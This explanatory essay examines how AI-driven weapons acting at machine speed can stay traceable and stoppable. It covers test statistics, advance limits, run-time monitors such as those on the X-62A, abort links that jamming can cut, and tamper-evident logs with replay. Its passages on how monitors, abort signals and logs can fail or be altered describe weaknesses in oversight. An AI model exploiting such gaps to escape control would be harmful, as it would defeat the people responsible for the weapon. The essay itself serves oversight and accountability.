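Public evidence on these drones comes mostly from manufacturers, officials and soldiers. Much of it describes what a drone can do, and it rarely documents how a particular strike happened. A video of a hit usually doesn't show whether a pilot or a computer was steering in the last seconds.

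### What an investigator could reconstruct

| Question | Lavender | Minab | Drone after jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data? | The surveillance data behind the score, if the military kept it | The old database entry and the separate 2019 note | Video up to the moment the link failed |
| Which model version? | Not public, and the score needed for a mark also changed | Not public, and less important because the wrong label was already in the database | Known only if the unit recorded what it had installed |
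| Who approved? | An officer, if the system logged the approval | A chain of staff and commanders, whose names are not public | The pilot who selected the target |
| On what grounds? | Perhaps only the mark and the target's sex | The listing as a Guard facility | What the pilot saw on the screen |

The drone leaves the weakest record of the final seconds, because the explosion destroys its memory. With Lavender, the most serious gap may be in the reasons for approving a target. If an officer checked only that the target was male, a log can show only that check as the reason for approval.

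Lavender comes closest to showing a military giving up explanations for speed. If the officers are right, the army shortened human review and stopped requiring anyone to ask why the machine had marked a person. In the Minab case, officials describe rushed and missing reviews, but nobody has shown that the military gave up an explanation it would otherwise have had. The Ukrainian drones fit neither description, because the pilot makes his choice before jamming takes away his control.

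Israeli and American commanders set the pace themselves, and no rival with faster, opaque AI forced their decisions. No public evidence suggests that Hamas or Iran could choose targets faster than the forces attacking them. The commanders could have spent some of the time the software saved on checking its proposals.

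## How can a weapon act at machine speed and still be traced and stopped?

A weapon can act at machine speed and remain traceable if people do most of their thinking before they switch it on and after it has fired. Beforehand, they test it and limit what, where, when and how often it may attack. While it operates, a simple program enforces those limits faster than a person could. Afterwards, investigators use its logs to reconstruct what it did. Stopping it is harder, because a person often can't react in time to prevent the first mistaken shot, though they can usually prevent later ones.

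### What a clean test record proves

US policy requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons, but even a perfect result proves less than it seems to. Suppose testers fly 300 harmless objects, such as balloons and friendly drones, past an automatic counter-drone battery, and it fires at none of them. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5 percent:

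(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n. With 300 clean trials, the testers can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. They would need 3,000 clean trials to be equally confident that it is below 0.1 percent.

An error rate of 1 percent may be far too high. If 400 birds a day fly past the battery, it would mean four launches a day. Testers would need about 438,000 error-free trials to show that the battery would fire at fewer than one bird a year. Civil aviation sets a far stricter standard, counting a failure as "extremely improbable" at a probability of about one in a billion flight hours (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). Showing this by testing alone would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night for over 340 years without a failure.

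The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble combat. Three hundred passes by one balloon on a calm afternoon provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials, and none about how the system handles gulls in fog. An enemy will look for conditions the testers missed, which is why the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail. If engineers retrain the network, the testers have to restart the count of trials.

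### Limits set in advance

A limit caps the harm a weapon can do when it goes wrong, while a test result only describes how often that happens. If a battery needs new permission after firing 12 interceptors, a faulty network can't fire a thirteenth without it, even if all its decisions are wrong.

Limits on area and target type work best when a machine can measure them. For example, software can check whether an object is below 500 meters and flying at 10 to 60 meters per second. To apply a limit like "enemy drones", it would have to rely on the same opaque judgment that the limit is meant to contain. A time limit keeps the weapon from operating after the commander's knowledge of the area is out of date.

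Limits also give lawyers something to assess. For weapons that need senior approval, the U.S. Department of Defense requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and another before fielding. A lawyer who can't tell why a network labels an object hostile can still work out what the weapon could hit in a given area during a given half hour.

The main drawback is that limits can stop a weapon when its owner most needs it. An enemy who knows that the battery pauses after 12 shots may send 13 drones.

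### A monitor that doesn't need to understand the network

A run-time monitor is a program that checks a controller's commands while the system operates and overrides any that would break a limit. The controller can be a neural network that nobody can interpret, as long as the monitor is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

One common design, the Simplex architecture, combines a high-performance controller, a simpler safe controller and a monitor that switches between them. *Certified Control* (2021) cites the Boeing 777 as a civilian example. The aircraft has a complex main flight controller, and a second controller based on the older 747's control laws keeps it within the limits of that earlier design. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system.

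Hobbs and colleagues describe a monitor that saved a pilot's life in May 2016. A student flying an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while his instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted at him three times to recover. The jet's automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did not use any information about why the aircraft was diving, so it would have done the same if a faulty neural network had been flying.

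A monitor has to act before the system reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. So the monitor must keep calculating whether the safe controller could avoid a violation if it took over now, and switch to that controller while it can still prevent one.

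### The X-62A and its opaque pilot

DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials tested whether AI could learn close air combat in a simulator. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) report in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that Heron Systems' software beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4 in the August 2020 final. Heron's software then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot. Five straight wins show that the software was very good, but at 95 percent confidence, the pilot might still win up to 45 percent of such fights. The software also had perfect information about both aircraft, which real sensors don't provide.

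DARPA and the US Air Force next put machine-learning agents in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16, for 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). The flights included dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in just over a second.

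The team kept these flights safe in several ways:

- It began with defensive maneuvers and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks later.
- Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time, though they never had to during the dogfights.
- The AI had to follow the Air Force's training rules, and Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that it complied with all of them.
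- The aircraft had a safety trip system, which disengages experimental software at set limits.

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the trip system with letting engineers change an AI pilot and fly it again within hours. Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, often overnight. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can change a controller without having to verify its monitor again, which makes such quick changes possible. But because the software may have changed from one day to the next, the 21 flights can't count as 21 trials of one system, and the log has to record which version flew each time.

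In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual monitor on the same aircraft. It mixes the pilot's command with a safe backup maneuver, in this case a level turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the smallest margin the aircraft would have to any limit if it began the backup maneuver now, and β sets how sharply the monitor intervenes. With β = 1, the backup has 5 percent of the control at a margin of 3 and 61 percent at a margin of 0.5. At zero margin, the backup has full control.

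The test pilot deliberately tried to break through altitude limits, a boundary on the map and a cap on g-force. The monitor passed all 14 tests over five flights. The g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g, because the real aircraft's response was more complex than the monitor's model of it. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. The monitor performed strongly against a pilot trying to break its limits, but a neural network might fail in ways that no pilot would. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a monitor over a neural network, but only in simulation.

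All this is still some way from combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A does not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI was flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. DARPA acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how far people can trust combat AI in real war.

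A shot can't be partly fired, so a weapon needs a monitor that either permits or blocks each launch. Choosing a backup action is also harder for a weapon than for an aircraft. Level flight is nearly always safe for an aircraft, but a battery that holds fire during an attack may leave its own base unprotected.

### Why an abort control can come too late

An abort control, which lets a person end an engagement, is the most direct way to make a weapon governable. Operator-supervised weapons must have one that works even when the weapon has failed. But Directive 3000.09 lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure, and either could also block the operator's abort signal.

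Designers can make the weapon stop when it loses contact. For example, the control station might send a short signal every half second, and the weapon would hold fire if none arrived for two seconds. The enemy could then keep the weapon from firing by jamming the signal. If the designers let it continue without a link, nobody can stop it once the link is lost. A buried cable solves most of this problem for a fixed battery. It can't help with a munition 50 kilometers away, which needs a tight limit on how long it can operate.

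The other problem is that a person may react too slowly. Suppose a launcher fires every five seconds, each interceptor takes four seconds to reach its target, and an officer needs 12 seconds from the first launch to notice a mistake, confirm it and press the stop button. By then, three interceptors have launched and two have hit. She prevents the fourth launch, and she might also save the third target, but only if the interceptor can destroy itself in flight.

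### Logs that reveal tampering, and replay

After a mistake, the people who ran a weapon may have reason to alter its records. A tamper-evident log makes changes visible, though it doesn't prevent them. For each new entry, the software computes a digital fingerprint from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone edits entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one used for entry 41. A person who controls the whole file could recompute every later fingerprint, so the system should regularly send the latest one to a separate office. This short code reveals nothing secret but is enough to expose a later change. The method can't show that an entry was true when it was recorded, so bad data from a faulty radar would still pass the check.

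To replay an engagement, an investigator runs the recorded inputs through the same version of the model, as in the checkpoint example. The log must include everything that affected the result:

- If the network combines ten seconds of radar data, the last frame is not enough.
- If the software uses random numbers, the log needs the value that started the sequence.
- If the network keeps learning in use, someone must have saved its weights as they were at that moment.
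- If the investigator uses a different type of processor, small rounding differences could tip a borderline score.

Once a replay reproduces the logged result, an investigator can change one input at a time, or run slower explanation methods, to find what led to that result. Janes' *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win* reports that Heron reviewed its software's flight patterns in debriefings to find performance problems. Air forces debrief human pilots in a similar way, but they can't have a pilot repeat the same fight with only one detail changed.

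### A counter-drone battery makes a mistake

In a hypothetical case, a battery defends a base with radar, a camera and an opaque network that picks targets. It fires every five seconds. The battery probably qualifies for the local-defense exemption from senior review, but officials still have to document why before formal development and again before fielding.

Testers have recorded 300 clean trials with harmless objects. An officer limits the weapon to objects that fly below 500 meters at 10 to 60 meters per second and send no friendly signal. It may fire at most 12 shots in 30 minutes, within a sector that excludes a nearby village. The monitor checks every launch against these limits.

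Suppose 40 drones approach and the officer switches the battery to automatic. One drone is inside the permitted sector, 60 meters from the village boundary and flying toward it at 20 meters per second. It will cross the boundary in three seconds, but an interceptor would take four seconds to reach it. The monitor therefore blocks the launch and records which limit applied.

The seventh shot destroys one of the base's own survey drones, whose identification transmitter has failed. The drone was within every limit, so the monitor allowed the launch. The officer recognizes the drone on the camera six seconds after the launch, two seconds too late. She halts the battery, checks that no other friendly drones are in the air, and switches it back on.

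The next day, an investigator confirms that nobody has altered the log, then replays the ten seconds of radar and video before the launch through version 6 of the network. She gets the same score, 0.91. When she replaces the drone's straight path toward the base with a circling one, the score falls to 0.30. The datasheet shows that the training data included no friendly drones returning to base. Engineers add examples and retrain the network, and the testers repeat all their tests. Until they finish, officers keep the battery on manual whenever friendly drones are out.

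| Measure | What it did at the battery | Traceability it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and legal review | Set a ceiling of 1 percent on errors, but only for conditions like those in the tests | Build records |
| Advance limits | Capped the attack at 12 shots in one sector | Operating logs, if they record who set the limits and when |
| Run-time monitor | Blocked the shot near the village | Operating logs, and an explanation of each blocked launch but not of the network's choices |
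| Abort control | Stopped later shots but not the seventh | None by itself, though the log can record its use |
| Tamper-evident log | Recorded inputs, scores, version and the officer's actions | Operating logs |
| Replay and offline explanation | Linked the error to the drone's straight path | Explanations of single outputs, a day later, with build records to show the cause |

### What limits, monitors and logs miss

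No officer can foresee everything that will enter the sector. A rescue helicopter with a broken transmitter might fly low and slowly enough to fall within the limits. Software can also behave in ways its designers didn't expect. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) warns of emergent behavior, which arises when parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody programmed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that neither testing nor formal verification can guarantee that a system will encounter only the behavior its designers expected, so it recommends a run-time monitor.

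But a monitor can enforce only what engineers can specify. Hobbs and colleagues quote a description of specification as "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in checking autonomous systems. An altitude limit is easy to write as a formula, but "don't shoot at anything friendly" is not, and if engineers could write a reliable formula for it, they would hardly need the network. Monitors therefore work best against errors of place, time and number, and worst against errors of identity, which are often what kills the wrong people. A monitor that relies on the same radar as the network will also repeat the radar's errors. Hobbs and colleagues add that monitors bring extra cost, more parts that can fail and more openings for a cyberattack.

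Logs can't prevent the first error, which may kill a helicopter's crew, but they can help prevent the same error from happening again. An armed force may run the same network in 50 batteries, so finding the fault in one lets it withdraw or correct all of them. This depends on someone reading the logs and having the authority to act. According to Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, the Pentagon's Responsible AI toolkit calls for continuous monitoring after deployment, including for changes in a system's data and surroundings and loss of skill among its users.

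Pressure for speed could weaken all of these measures before a weapon reaches a unit. A briefing slide from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, lists the risk that the armed services will field AI before testers can define and carry out adequate tests. A battery with an excellent log would be traceable even if it had undergone few tests, but its first real trials would take place in combat.
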